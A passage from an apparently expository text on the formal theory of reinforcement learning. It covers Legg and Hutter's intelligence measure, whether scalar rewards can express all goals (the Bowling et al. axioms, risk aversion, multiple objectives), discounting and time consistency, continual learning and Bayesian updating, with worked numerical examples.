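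In the two rooms, the goal could be a sign on the wall that reads "living room" or "sauna". The sign would not help the agent there, because heating the room until it is hot is right in both cases and reveals the reward for each temperature. If the agent had to find the one rewarded setting among a million, being able to read the sign could save it almost the entire search.

However, an untrained agent doesn't know what the sign means. It learns this from rewards, because the same actions earn different rewards under different signs. After training, it can use the sign to apply what it has learned as soon as an episode begins.

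### Goals in words

A language model asked to keep a room comfortable will have some idea of what to do, even if it has never received a reward in that room. In 2007, Legg and Hutter could not assume that a machine would understand instructions. Today that assumption is reasonable for many of the systems people most want to test, but not for a fly or a simple learning algorithm, which their definition also has to cover.

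Words cannot entirely replace the reward signal, which in this framework both conveys the goal to the agent and gives the tester a number for scoring the agent. An instruction can convey the goal, but the tester still needs a way to score the agent. If a user asks for a comfortable room, for example, the tester needs some way to determine whether the model succeeded, such as a thermometer with a list of rewards, a test program or a human judge.

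In the formal framework, an instruction is an observation. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which uses visual puzzles, mazes and command-line tasks, therefore counts the text describing a task to the agent as part of the environment. Rewriting the description creates a different environment, even if the task stays the same.

Testers can also withhold the instructions on purpose. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of interactive puzzles, does this because it is meant to measure, among other things, the ability to set goals without instructions. The agent has to work out both the rules and the conditions for winning, so a poor result could mean that it never identified the goal. Legg and Hutter noted the same ambiguity in animal tests.

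An instruction also works differently from the rewards that developers use to train a language model. During training, an algorithm changes the model's policy by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so that responses like those that earned high rewards become more likely. An instruction leaves the parameters unchanged but becomes part of the history, so the same policy produces different actions. The ability to follow instructions need not come from rewards alone. Wyeth and Hutter note that developers now train leading systems mainly to predict the next piece of text, although reinforcement learning still plays an important role.

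It is therefore unclear which system Legg and Hutter's definition should apply to. One candidate is the whole system that receives rewards and learns from them, including the training algorithm. *From AGI to ASI* chooses this system for comparisons with AIXI because AIXI is itself a learning algorithm. To compare AIXI with a trained model, researchers would first have to give AIXI the same training data.

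The other candidate is the trained model, whose parameters no longer change. It is also a policy in the formal sense. A tester could score it by including the rewards in the text it reads, and it might use them to improve as the interaction went on. But training may have taught it to follow instructions instead of pursuing numbers in its text. Suppose a user asks it to run the living room as a sauna. If it complies, it collects 2.2 in reward over the first six cycles, when it could have had 3.6. The user would be satisfied, but the model would score badly on Legg and Hutter's measure.

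## Which goals a reward signal can express

Heating the living room and heating the sauna were different tasks with the same heater because their rewards differed. The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004, extends this to everything people mean by goals and purposes. In his view, having a goal amounts to "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". A scalar is a single number, not a list of them.

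Legg and Hutter's measure covers only goals that an environment can convey through rewards. If some goals can't be conveyed this way, an agent could be good at achieving them and get no credit for it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) points out that if rewards could express every goal, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence, given the computer scientist John McCarthy's description of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.

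In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed a different idea, that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception and language, serve to maximise reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), quote Silver and colleagues' example of an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, or set up a company.

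The reward hypothesis concerns the goals that rewards can express, while "Reward is enough" concerns the abilities that arise from pursuing rewards. Either could be true without the other. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might become highly intelligent even if nobody could express justice as a numerical reward. A reward can also express the goal of winning at tic-tac-toe without producing much intelligence.

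### From preferences to numbers

Sutton's statement is too loose to prove or refute, so Bowling and colleagues define each part of it precisely. They treat a goal as a set of preferences about what happens. Because an agent can rarely guarantee a particular history, the preferences compare probability distributions over finite histories. For example, someone might prefer a 90 per cent chance of a warm evening to the certainty of a hot one. The histories contain observations and actions but no rewards, since the question is whether suitable rewards exist.

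The preferences are defined over distributions of histories, independently of the environment, which only determines how likely each history is under each policy. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, it always produces the better distribution. A reward expresses the goal if expected total reward, discounted where necessary, ranks all policies in the same order as the preferences. This standard is demanding because the reward must rank even bad policies correctly against each other.

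John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, had already proved a theorem showing that preferences of this kind correspond to numbers when they satisfy four axioms. Suppose somebody prefers a warm evening to a hot one, and a hot evening to a cold one.

Completeness means that a person can compare any two options, either preferring one or finding them equally good. Transitivity means that if they prefer a warm evening to a mild one, and a mild evening to a cold one, they also prefer a warm evening to a cold one.

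Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. A person who prefers a warm room to a hot one should still want the heater set to warm if it has a 50 per cent chance of failing and leaving the room cold.

Continuity means that if a person ranks one option between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good to them as getting the middle option for certain. For example, a person who prefers a warm evening to a hot one, and a hot one to a cold one, would find some gamble between warm and cold exactly as good as a certain hot evening.

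The break-even gamble also shows how to assign numbers to outcomes. If a cold evening counts as 0, a warm one as 1, and the break-even probability is 30 per cent, then a hot evening is worth 0.3, as in the living room. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some utility function gives every outcome a number and expected utility ranks the options in order of preference. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every utility or adding 5 to each leaves the preferences unchanged. Abel and Ho (2026) conclude in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. They compare rewards to the syntax of a language, with preferences as the meaning.

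### Rewards that depend on the whole history

The theorem gives a utility to a complete history, whereas rewards arrive one at a time. Bowling and colleagues get from one to the other by subtraction. Let h be the history so far and t the next transition, which consists of an observation and the action that follows it. The reward for t is

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

where h·t means h followed by t. Suppose the utility is 0 at the start and then 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6 after successive transitions. The rewards are 0.2, 0.7 and −0.3, which add up to the final utility of 0.6. The intermediate utilities always cancel in this way, so the first four axioms are enough to guarantee some reward that expresses the goal.

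When the reward for a transition depends on what came before it, whoever calculates the reward may need to remember everything that has happened, and the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length. Most reinforcement learning therefore uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest transition.

Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal indifference, to identify the goals that Markov rewards can express. It assigns each transition t a number γ(t) between 0 and 1. If A and B are two possible futures, putting t in front of both multiplies the difference between them by γ(t):

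u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

The formal version states the same condition without utilities, as indifference between two gambles. One gives t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and B otherwise. The other gives t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and A otherwise.

When γ(t) is 1, both gambles are coin tosses. Suppose t is a cold hour, A is a warm evening and B is a hot evening. One toss gives either a cold hour followed by a warm evening, or a hot evening straight away. The other gives either a cold hour followed by a hot evening, or a warm evening straight away. Both give the same chances of a cold hour and of each kind of evening, so under the axiom they are equally good, but a person who enjoys warmth more after being cold would disagree.

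The main theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward r and a discount function γ exist such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

with a utility of 0 for the empty history. The proof takes only a few lines. Let B in the earlier equation be the empty history, which leaves u(t·A) − u(t) = γ(t)u(A). Defining r(t) as u(t) then gives the recursion. Conversely, if the recursion holds, subtracting u(t·B) from u(t·A) cancels r(t) and gives back the axiom.

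For three transitions, the recursion gives the discounted sum of rewards r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). The preferences therefore determine the discounting as well as the rewards.

### Two goals beyond Markov rewards

The theorem explains two counterexamples in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). One kind of task in the paper is a set of acceptable policies, which a reward has to make better than all the others.

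The "steady state" counterexample has two states and two actions. The agent starts in the left state and never reaches the right one. The only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the left state and would take action 1 in the right. No reward can rank this policy above one that takes action 2 in both states, because the two policies produce identical histories. The task satisfies every axiom that could apply to it but violates the assumption that preferences between policies depend on the histories they produce. An employer might reasonably prefer one guard to another because of how each would have behaved in a fire that never broke out, even if everything that did happen would have been the same with either guard.

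In the "entailment" counterexample, the agent must take a different action in each of two states. For example, it might walk through two rooms, pressing a red or green button in each, with the goal of pressing different colors. A Markov reward gives each button in the second room a single value, whatever the agent pressed before, so it cannot make green better after red and red better after green. The goal violates temporal indifference, under which a transition can shrink the difference between two futures but never reverse it.

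Adding information about earlier steps to the latest transition solves this problem. If a light in the second room shows which button the agent pressed in the first, a reward of 1 for pressing the other colour expresses the goal. Abel and colleagues give another example, in which an agent has to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. They show that no Markov reward expresses this task when the state contains only the agent's position. A Markov reward could express it if the state also recorded the agent's first move.

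Such failures also occur outside specially built examples. Abel and colleagues developed an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or shows that none exists. They ran it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But people don't choose their goals at random, so these proportions are weak evidence of how often a real designer would run into the problem.

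### Universal agents with general utilities

Legg and Hutter's framework avoids the entailment problem because the environment μ can make the next reward depend on the entire history. It can therefore reward the agent for pressing a different button without needing a light. Wyeth and Hutter note that results on the reward hypothesis typically rely on Markov assumptions, which do not apply to universal agents such as AIXI.

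A utility-maximising version of AIXI provably has an optimal policy if its utility function is continuous. Continuity here means that as a history gets longer, whatever can still happen makes less and less difference to its utility. This is a different condition from von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity.

Without this condition, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent can take action 1 at any step, but it gets a reward only the first time, equal to 1 − 1/t if that happens at step t. Acting first at step 2 earns 0.5, and acting first at step 100 earns 0.99. Whenever the agent first acts, it would have earned more by waiting one more step, but if it waits forever it earns nothing.

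Rewards can express every goal that a continuous utility function can, provided that they may be negative and may depend on the whole history. Giving a reward of u(h·t) − u(h) after each transition still works, and continuity ensures that the running total approaches the right value if the history never ends. Legg and Hutter's rewards cannot be negative, so their framework is somewhat narrower. Wyeth and Hutter's version has the practical advantage that the agent evaluates the history, so nothing in the environment has to keep track of it.

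### Limits on an average

Extra memory does not help with goals that violate the first four axioms. One example is constrained objectives, which maximise one expected total while keeping another within a limit. Bowling and colleagues use an environment with two actions and four histories to show that such objectives can violate both independence and continuity.

The problem also arises for a taxi company that wants to maximize expected fares while keeping expected energy use to at most 10 units a day. Suppose its taxi can spend a day in three ways.

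| Day | Fares | Energy used |
|---|---|---|
| Drive slowly | 4 | 8 |
| Drive fast | 10 | 14 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 2 |

Driving slowly is better than driving fast, because driving fast exceeds the energy limit. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxi must stay parked. If it drives slowly when it can, its expected earnings are 2 and its expected energy use is 5 units. If it drives fast when it can, its expected earnings are 5 and its expected energy use is 8 units, which is within the limit. Driving fast is now better, which violates independence because the toss mixes both options equally with the same parked day.

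The preferences over the three days violate continuity because no gamble between slow and fast driving is exactly as good as parking. Driving slowly is best, parking is second, and driving fast is worst because it breaks the limit. If the chance of slow driving is at least two-thirds, the gamble stays within the limit and earns at least 4, which is much better than parking. If the chance is any lower, the gamble breaks the limit and is worse than parking.

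Bowling and colleagues see this as a problem with the goal. Before the toss, the company's best plan is for the taxi to drive fast if it is free to go. Once the toss has freed the taxi, the best choice is to drive slowly. So how the taxi should drive depends on the possibility that it would have spent the day parked, even though it did not. They find it much harder to defend this dependence than to reject independence in the abstract.

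The company has a better defence if the limit applies to average use over a year, because the parked days then actually happen and are part of the history. A utility function can take the whole year into account, at least if the company would accept a small risk of exceeding the limit in return for enough extra income.

### Aversion to risk

Some forms of risk aversion fit all five axioms. Let x be the total amount of money an agent receives, and let its utility be 1 − e^(−x). Each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before, so the agent prefers a certain dollar to an even chance of two dollars or nothing. If the first transition pays x₁ and the rest pay x₂, then

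1 − e^(−x₁−x₂) = (1 − e^(−x₁)) + e^(−x₁) × (1 − e^(−x₂))

This is the recursion in the theorem, with a reward of 1 − e^(−x₁) and a discount of e^(−x₁). The reward differs from the payment, and a larger payment makes later money count less.

If utility is the square root of x, the first four axioms still hold but temporal indifference does not, because the agent's attitude to a gamble depends on how much it already has. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) covers a similar distinction for dynamic programming, a family of methods that build the best plan out of best plans for its later stages. For tasks of limited length without discounting, the ordinary methods can maximise an expected utility only if the utility is the total reward or an exponential function of it. Adding a "stock", a running record of past rewards, to the state lets dynamic programming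 handle many more objectives.

A third kind of risk aversion subtracts a penalty for variance from the mean total reward. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. If the random results are equally likely, an agent that always chooses 1 ends up with 1 or 2, for a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. An agent that chooses the opposite of its first reward always ends up with 1, so its variance is zero. The second policy is better if the penalty is more than twice the variance. Because the right choice depends on the first reward, Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to temporal indifference and suggest adding that reward to the state.

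This makes it possible to reward the best policy, but the goal as a whole is still not rational by their standard, because the variance penalty also violates independence. Suppose the penalty is three times the variance. A certain 1 is better than a certain 0, yet an even chance of 1 or 0 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than a certain 0, so the agent would turn down a chance of winning something with no risk of loss. Few people would defend that goal, so the fact that a reward can't fully express it is only a weak objection to the reward hypothesis.

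The economist Maurice Allais found a more sympathetic case. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. This combination violates independence, because both options within each choice give the same result in 89 per cent of cases ($1 million in the first choice, nothing in the second), and the two choices are otherwise identical. Bowling and colleagues respond to such evidence by saying that people's behaviour can depart from their goals. This is plausible if people change their minds once somebody explains the inconsistency, but some people want certainty for its own sake.

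### Several objectives

Vamplew and colleagues argue that much of intelligence consists of balancing conflicting objectives, such as speed and safety. They accept that a scalar reward can be a weighted sum of several objectives but point out that some good compromises can never maximise such a sum. Suppose one policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 for both. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced policy's weighted sum is always 4, while at least one of the others gets 5 or more. Somebody who cares most about the lower score would still choose the balanced policy.

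This argument counts against fixed weights more than against scalar rewards. If each history's utility is the lower of its two scores, the utility is a single number and satisfies the first four axioms. It violates temporal indifference, because extra comfort matters only when comfort is the lower score, but keeping a running record of both scores removes this violation. If the goal's value is instead the lower of the two expected scores, it violates independence, because each of the extreme policies is worth 0 but a coin toss between them is worth 5.

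Vamplew and colleagues also mention lexicographic orderings, which rank options by the first objective and use the second only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a simple condition that leads to such an ordering. It assumes an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than any gamble among safe outcomes. This violates continuity. If the bad outcome is a fatal crash, a journey with a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash is worse than the dullest safe journey, but without that chance it may be better. In that case, no probability of a crash makes the two journeys equally good.

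In the 1950s, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that preferences without continuity still have utilities if the other three axioms hold, but each utility may be a list of numbers. The first position where two lists differ determines which ranks higher. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to rewards. In one of their examples, an agent gives up a high reward when another route is safer, but takes the higher reward when both routes are equally safe, so it has to track both the probability of staying safe and the expected reward. They also show that the best policies for such goals keep many convenient properties of ordinary reinforcement learning that are lost with constrained objectives.

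Almost every journey carries some risk of a fatal crash, so a taxi that gave safety absolute priority would stay in the garage whenever that was even slightly safer. A very large but finite penalty for crashes seems closer to what most people want, and a scalar reward can express it. In a given environment with a finite number of policies to compare, a large enough penalty reproduces the lexicographic order. But the penalty may have to change from one environment to the next, because differences in risk can be arbitrarily small.

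Some arguments for using several reward signals do not depend on what a single reward can express. Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, and that people can more easily check which trade-off it made. They also think designers will find it easier to specify several rewards than one number that captures everything. The theorem establishes that a suitable reward exists, but it gives designers little help in writing that reward down.

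Their biological evidence is less persuasive. They point out that animals have separate drives for food, water and social contact, and that the brain values food more highly when an animal is hungry. But a scalar reward can also vary with hunger, as it did in Singh, Lewis and Barto's simulation. The evidence is more about how brains work than about which goals rewards can express.

### Values that cannot be compared

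Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan raise a different problem, with completeness. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they mention pairs of things people care about that might not be comparable overall, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. Similarly, we can compare a stick with a billiard ball by length or by mass, but it makes no sense to ask which is greater overall.

Having no ranking of two options is different from finding them equally good. If somebody is indifferent between two careers, a slightly higher salary in one should make them prefer it. Often it doesn't, which suggests that they have no ranking of the two. The completeness axiom rules that out.

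An agent has to act even when its goal doesn't rank the options, so a designer who uses a reward has to supply the missing comparison. The reward will then treat one option as better, or both as equally good, where the original goal did neither. The resulting agent may behave acceptably, but its reward expresses a more definite goal than the designer had. Preferences that violate the completeness axiom can still be treated mathematically, using a version of utility theory that Robert Aumann developed in 1962.

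The axioms are not equally well justified. Transitivity is hard to give up, since somebody with circular preferences can always find a better option than the one they have. There is a good argument for independence, although the Allais choices show that many people don't follow it. Completeness and continuity exclude goals that a thoughtful person could hold, such as leaving two values unranked or refusing to trade safety for anything.

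Of the conditions in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, temporal indifference is the hardest to defend as a requirement of rationality. Keeping a promise is a reasonable goal, but whether an action keeps it depends on what somebody promised earlier. The theorem allows this goal if the latest observation includes a record of the promise. Legg and Hutter's framework also allows it, because the environment can store the promise for the agent.

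## Turning a stream of rewards into a measure of success

The obvious measure of an agent's success in an environment is the sum of its rewards, but which of two agents scores higher can depend on when the adding stops. Legg and Hutter show this with two imaginary agents. A steady agent earns 0.9 in every cycle from the start. An explorer spends its first 80 cycles trying out actions and averages only 0.2 per cycle, but then knows how to earn 1 in every cycle.

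| Cycles completed | Steady agent's total | Explorer's total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 36 |
| 640 | 576 | 576 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 936 |

The explorer falls behind by 0.7 per cycle for 80 cycles, or 56 in all. It then catches up by 0.1 per cycle, which takes another 560 cycles. Which agent did better therefore depends on how long they run. Running both forever doesn't settle which is better, because both totals are then infinite.

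### Geometric discounting

The standard solution is to give later rewards less weight. Geometric discounting multiplies the reward in cycle i by γ^i, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a policy in an environment is then

V = (1/Γ) × E(γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …)

where E is the expected value over all the histories that the policy and the environment can produce, and Γ is the sum of the weights, γ + γ² + γ³ + …. Dividing by Γ keeps the value between 0 and 1, like the rewards. (Bowling and colleagues' theorem lets the discount vary from one transition to the next, but here it is the same throughout.)

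With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is 10 cycles away and about 0.004 if it is 100 cycles away. The steady agent has a value of 0.9 whatever γ is. The explorer's value is 0.2 + 0.8γ^80, which is 0.21 for γ = 0.95 and 0.94 for γ = 0.999. The two agents have equal values when γ is about 0.9983.

Legg and Hutter use the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), to describe how far ahead such an agent looks. It is 20 cycles for γ = 0.95 and about 600 for the γ at which the two agents tie. The horizon is only a rule of thumb, since at γ = 0.95 the cycles after the first 20 still carry 36 per cent of the weight. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) instead uses the number of cycles that carry the first half of the weight, which is 14 for γ = 0.95.

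For any horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Similarly, suppose an agent can either take 0.1 in every cycle, or get nothing for n cycles and then 1 in every cycle after that. With γ = 0.95, the agent will wait 44 cycles but not 45, although waiting would eventually bring in ten times as much per cycle. There is still a limit with γ = 0.99, at 229 cycles.

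The same thing happens with slot machines. Hutter notes that for any γ below 1, even a gambler who uses the evidence as well as possible can get stuck on an inferior machine. Testing the other machine lowers the expected reward now, and the discounted benefit may be too small to justify it.

Legg and Hutter's underlying objection to geometric discounting is that γ is a free parameter. They wanted a single definition of intelligence, and each value of γ gives a different one.

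### A horizon that grows with age

Legg and Hutter considered weights of 1/i² instead of γ^i. Hutter studied the similar weights 1/(i(i+1)), which are easier to add up. From cycle k onwards they sum to exactly 1/k, and from cycle 2k onwards to 1/(2k), so half of the remaining weight always falls within the next k cycles. An agent therefore looks about 20 cycles ahead in its 20th cycle and about 1,000 ahead in its 1,000th. Hutter suggests that people are similar, since at age k they rarely plan more than k years ahead.

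These weights don't require a choice of time scale, but they strongly favour early rewards. The first cycle alone carries half of the total weight, and the first 80 carry 80/81 of it, so the explorer's value is only 0.21. An agent choosing between the two reward streams later in life would prefer the explorer's only after cycle 560. The weights are therefore more attractive for planning than for scoring an agent's whole life.

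### Changing plans

An agent's choices can also depend on whether it counts i from the start of its life or from the present. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give the example that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, the same people choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

Hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + κt, can produce this reversal. If κ is 1, the $110 is initially worth 110/32, or about 3.4, and the $100 is worth 100/31, or about 3.2. Thirty days later, the $110 is worth 55 and the $100 is worth 100. Geometric discounting can't produce it, because each extra day of delay multiplies the value by the same γ.

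Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if, in each cycle, the weights it gives to the remaining cycles are proportional to the weights it gave them at the start. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, only geometric discounting meets this condition, as the economist Robert Strotz had shown in 1955. If each cycle has a fixed weight, any weights meet it. An agent that uses the weights 1/i² therefore keeps to its plans if i counts cycles from the start of its life, but not if the count restarts in every cycle.

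Inconsistency can leave an agent with nothing. In a game like Wyeth and Hutter's, an agent can claim a single reward, which grows from 1/2 in the first cycle to 2/3 in the second, 3/4 in the third and so on until it is claimed. An agent that considers only the current cycle and the next always prefers to wait one more cycle, so it never claims the reward. A geometric discounter with γ = 0.95 claims it in the fourth cycle, when it is worth 4/5.

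Chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have the same kind of horizon. Lattimore and Hutter think serious problems are rare in practice, presumably because few games have rewards like these. They also prove that slight inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in the weights, cause only small losses.

An agent that knows it will change its mind can treat its future selves as other players in a game. The agent with the two-cycle horizon could then wait in the first cycle and claim 2/3 in the second. It would keep to this plan if it expected to wait in the third cycle, because refusing the 2/3 would earn it nothing within its horizon. But a plan to claim in odd-numbered cycles is equally stable and yields only 1/2, so this reasoning doesn't always determine what the agent should do.

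Some researchers want to allow preference reversals. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) criticizes geometric discounting because it cannot reproduce the reversals seen in people and animals, and extends reinforcement learning methods to more general discount functions. Allowing reversals makes sense for modelling behaviour, but in a measure of success, a reversal would mean that the better of two plans could become the worse one merely because time had passed.

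### Average reward

Another approach is to average the reward per cycle over an ever longer period. The steady agent then scores 0.9 and the explorer scores 1, with no parameter to choose. However, nothing that happens in any finite period affects the score, so the explorer would still score 1 if it needed a billion cycles to learn.

An agent that maximises this average may also put things off. Hutter writes that "immortal agents are lazy". In the game with the single payment, an agent with a known lifetime should claim the payment in its last cycle, and one that lives forever never claims it.

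Some reward streams have no long-run average. If an agent earns 1 for one cycle, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, 0 for the next eight and so on, its average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

Hutter also compared the long-run average reward with the discounted value of an agent's future rewards as the agent gets older. He proved that if both converge, they converge to the same limit, in any environment and for any weights that never increase and have a finite sum. The choice between them therefore matters mostly for an agent's early cycles and for agents whose performance never converges.

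### A limit on the total reward

Legg and Hutter point out that discounting does two jobs. It keeps the total finite, and it determines how much sooner rewards count relative to later ones. They hand both jobs to the environment by requiring that its total reward never exceed 1. The value is then just the expected total:

V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

Their example of a playground slide meets this requirement. In each cycle at the bottom, the agent can rest or climb. Resting in cycle k earns a reward of 2^(−k−4), and climbing earns nothing. In the cycle after a climb, the agent slides down regardless of its action, which earns 2^(−k). The table lists each reward under the cycle in which the agent makes the move.

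| Policy | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 | Total over all cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rest | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/128 | 1/256 | 1/16 |
| Climb, slide, climb, slide … | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/3 |

An agent that maximises only its next reward will rest, because resting gives 1/32 immediately and climbing gives 0. Legg and Hutter's simplest learning agents do this 90 per cent of the time and otherwise act at random. Their random climbs help a little, but even if they knew all the rewards from the start, their expected total would be only about 0.08. An agent that maximises the sum of its next two rewards will climb, because 0 + 1/4 is more than 1/32 + 1/64.

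The slide's rewards halve with each cycle, so the game is equivalent to one that always gives a reward of 1/16 for resting and 1 for sliding, with a discount factor of γ = 1/2. The environment has its own time scale, and an agent that doesn't look far enough ahead loses reward.

This approach restricts which environments qualify. The game with the steady agent and the explorer doesn't, because the steady agent has already collected 1.8 after two cycles. No qualifying environment can give a reward of 0.01 or more in over 100 cycles, so an agent that keeps succeeding must receive smaller and smaller rewards.

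A designer can make the game qualify by shrinking its rewards over time, and Legg and Hutter suggest geometric or harmonic discounting as simple ways to do this. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the steady agent wins 0.9 to 0.21, while with γ = 0.999, the explorer wins 0.94 to 0.9. The time scale still matters, but it now depends on how much each version of the game counts in the overall score.

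Lattimore and Hutter argue that a designer can build much more complicated preferences about timing into an environment than into a list of weights, but that explicit weights let the designer directly adjust how short-sighted an agent is. Some critics object that nothing about the universe requires an agent's total reward to be limited. Legg and Hutter reply that the limit would be part of the goal system, not the universe.

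### When learning never ends

The explorer learns for 80 cycles and then has nothing left to learn. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan argue that reinforcement learning research usually treats learning this way, as a search that ends when the agent finds a solution. An agent learning backgammon, for instance, can stop learning once it plays optimally. They want researchers to also study learning as adaptation that continues indefinitely, but they leave open how to evaluate an agent that has no solution to find.

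Researchers call this subject continual reinforcement learning. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) classifies continual problems by what changes in the environment and what drives the change. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) instead calls a problem continual if the best agents never stop learning.

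The formal definition starts with a chosen set of basic policies, such as all those that a particular neural network can represent. Learning means switching between these policies in response to experience. An agent stops learning if, from some point on, it always behaves like one of them. In a continual problem, none of the best agents ever stops learning.

A grid world that has ten versions with different walls and rewards illustrates the definition. At each step, the grid world has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching versions, and the agent sees only its position. The experiment compared two Q-learning agents over 250 runs. One always adjusted its estimates by the same proportion after new experience, while the other made smaller and smaller adjustments until it effectively stopped learning. The agent that kept learning earned a higher average reward, which the paper describes as unsurprising.

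Whether a problem is continual depends on the choice of basic policies. Suppose the casino from the Two Coins Game occasionally replaces the coins at a table, sometimes with two-headed ones. If the basic policies are "always guess 0", "always guess 1" and "always guess 2", the best player never stops switching between them. But "work out the odds from everything so far and make the best guess" is also a single policy, and if the set includes it, the best player can use it forever. Abel, Precup and colleagues argue that the choice is not arbitrary in practice, because memory and computing power limit which policies a designer can use.

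In Legg and Hutter's framework, π gives an agent's action for every possible history, so it already covers everything the agent will ever learn. Their measure can therefore score an agent that never stops learning, and μ can describe an environment that never stops changing. But learning that happens very late can hardly affect the score, because total reward is limited and so the expected reward still to come shrinks towards zero as any given agent gets older.

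Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, object to expected total reward itself. A tester has to run the agent repeatedly from the same starting point to estimate it, and the real world can't be reset. This is a serious problem for a robot at work, but less so for Legg and Hutter, because their definition requires only that the expected value exist and their proposed tests would use simulated environments that can be restarted.

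Bowling and Elelimy propose to judge agents by deviation regret. For each situation an agent encountered, they ask how much more reward it could have expected over the next stretch of time if it had changed its behaviour in some systematic way, such as following one fixed policy. They then average these amounts. An agent is "hindsight rational" if its average regret approaches zero for every change on a given list.

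If one action always gives a reward of 1, and the list includes the fixed policy of always taking it, the explorer passes this test because its 80 poor cycles affect the average less and less. The steady agent fails because it could always have done better by switching. The test doesn't require choosing whether to compare them after 100 cycles or 1,000.

However, regret only compares what an agent could do from its current situation, even if the agent brought that situation about. Suppose an agent walks into a room that it can never leave and where every action gives zero reward. No other action would help there, so it has no further regret, and its average regret approaches zero. Yet it might have received far more reward by staying outside. Bowling and Elelimy accept that deviation regret can't rank agents in general, because different agents end up in different situations. They concede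 that leaderboards and benchmarks may still have to use expected discounted reward.

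## How an agent learns the environment's rules

The explorer that spent its first 80 cycles trying out actions was learning the rules of its environment. An agent can do this systematically by keeping a list of hypotheses, each of which fully describes a possible environment, and weighting each by the probability that it is true. After every percept, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that percept, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, which the casino player used to judge whether the coins were two-headed. Evidence rarely settles a question as completely as a single tail could in that case.

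Suppose the coins in the Two Coins Game are either fair, with a prior probability (the probability before any evidence) of 0.9, or biased so that each lands heads 80 per cent of the time, with a prior probability of 0.1. Fair coins show two heads with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and biased ones with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the first round shows two heads, the weights become 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 for fair coins and 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.064 for biased ones. The probability that the coins are biased is then 0.064/(0.225 + 0.064) ≈ 0.22.

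| Rounds so far, all with two heads | Probability of bias | Chance of one head next | Chance of two heads next | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 2 |

The player should switch to guessing 2 once the probability that the coins are biased passes 0.44. This threshold is below 0.5 because guessing 2 instead of 1 raises the chance of winning by 0.32 if the coins are biased and lowers it by only 0.25 if they are fair. New evidence can later reverse the decision. For example, if the fourth round shows no heads, the probability of bias falls from 0.65 to 0.23, and the best guess is 1 again.

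Bayes' rule can only shift probability among the hypotheses on the list. Suppose a trickster controls the coins and makes them alternate between two heads and no heads from round to round. Each pair of rounds multiplies the odds of bias by 0.41, so the player becomes more and more certain that the coins are fair. The player therefore guesses 1 every time and never wins.

### Every computable environment

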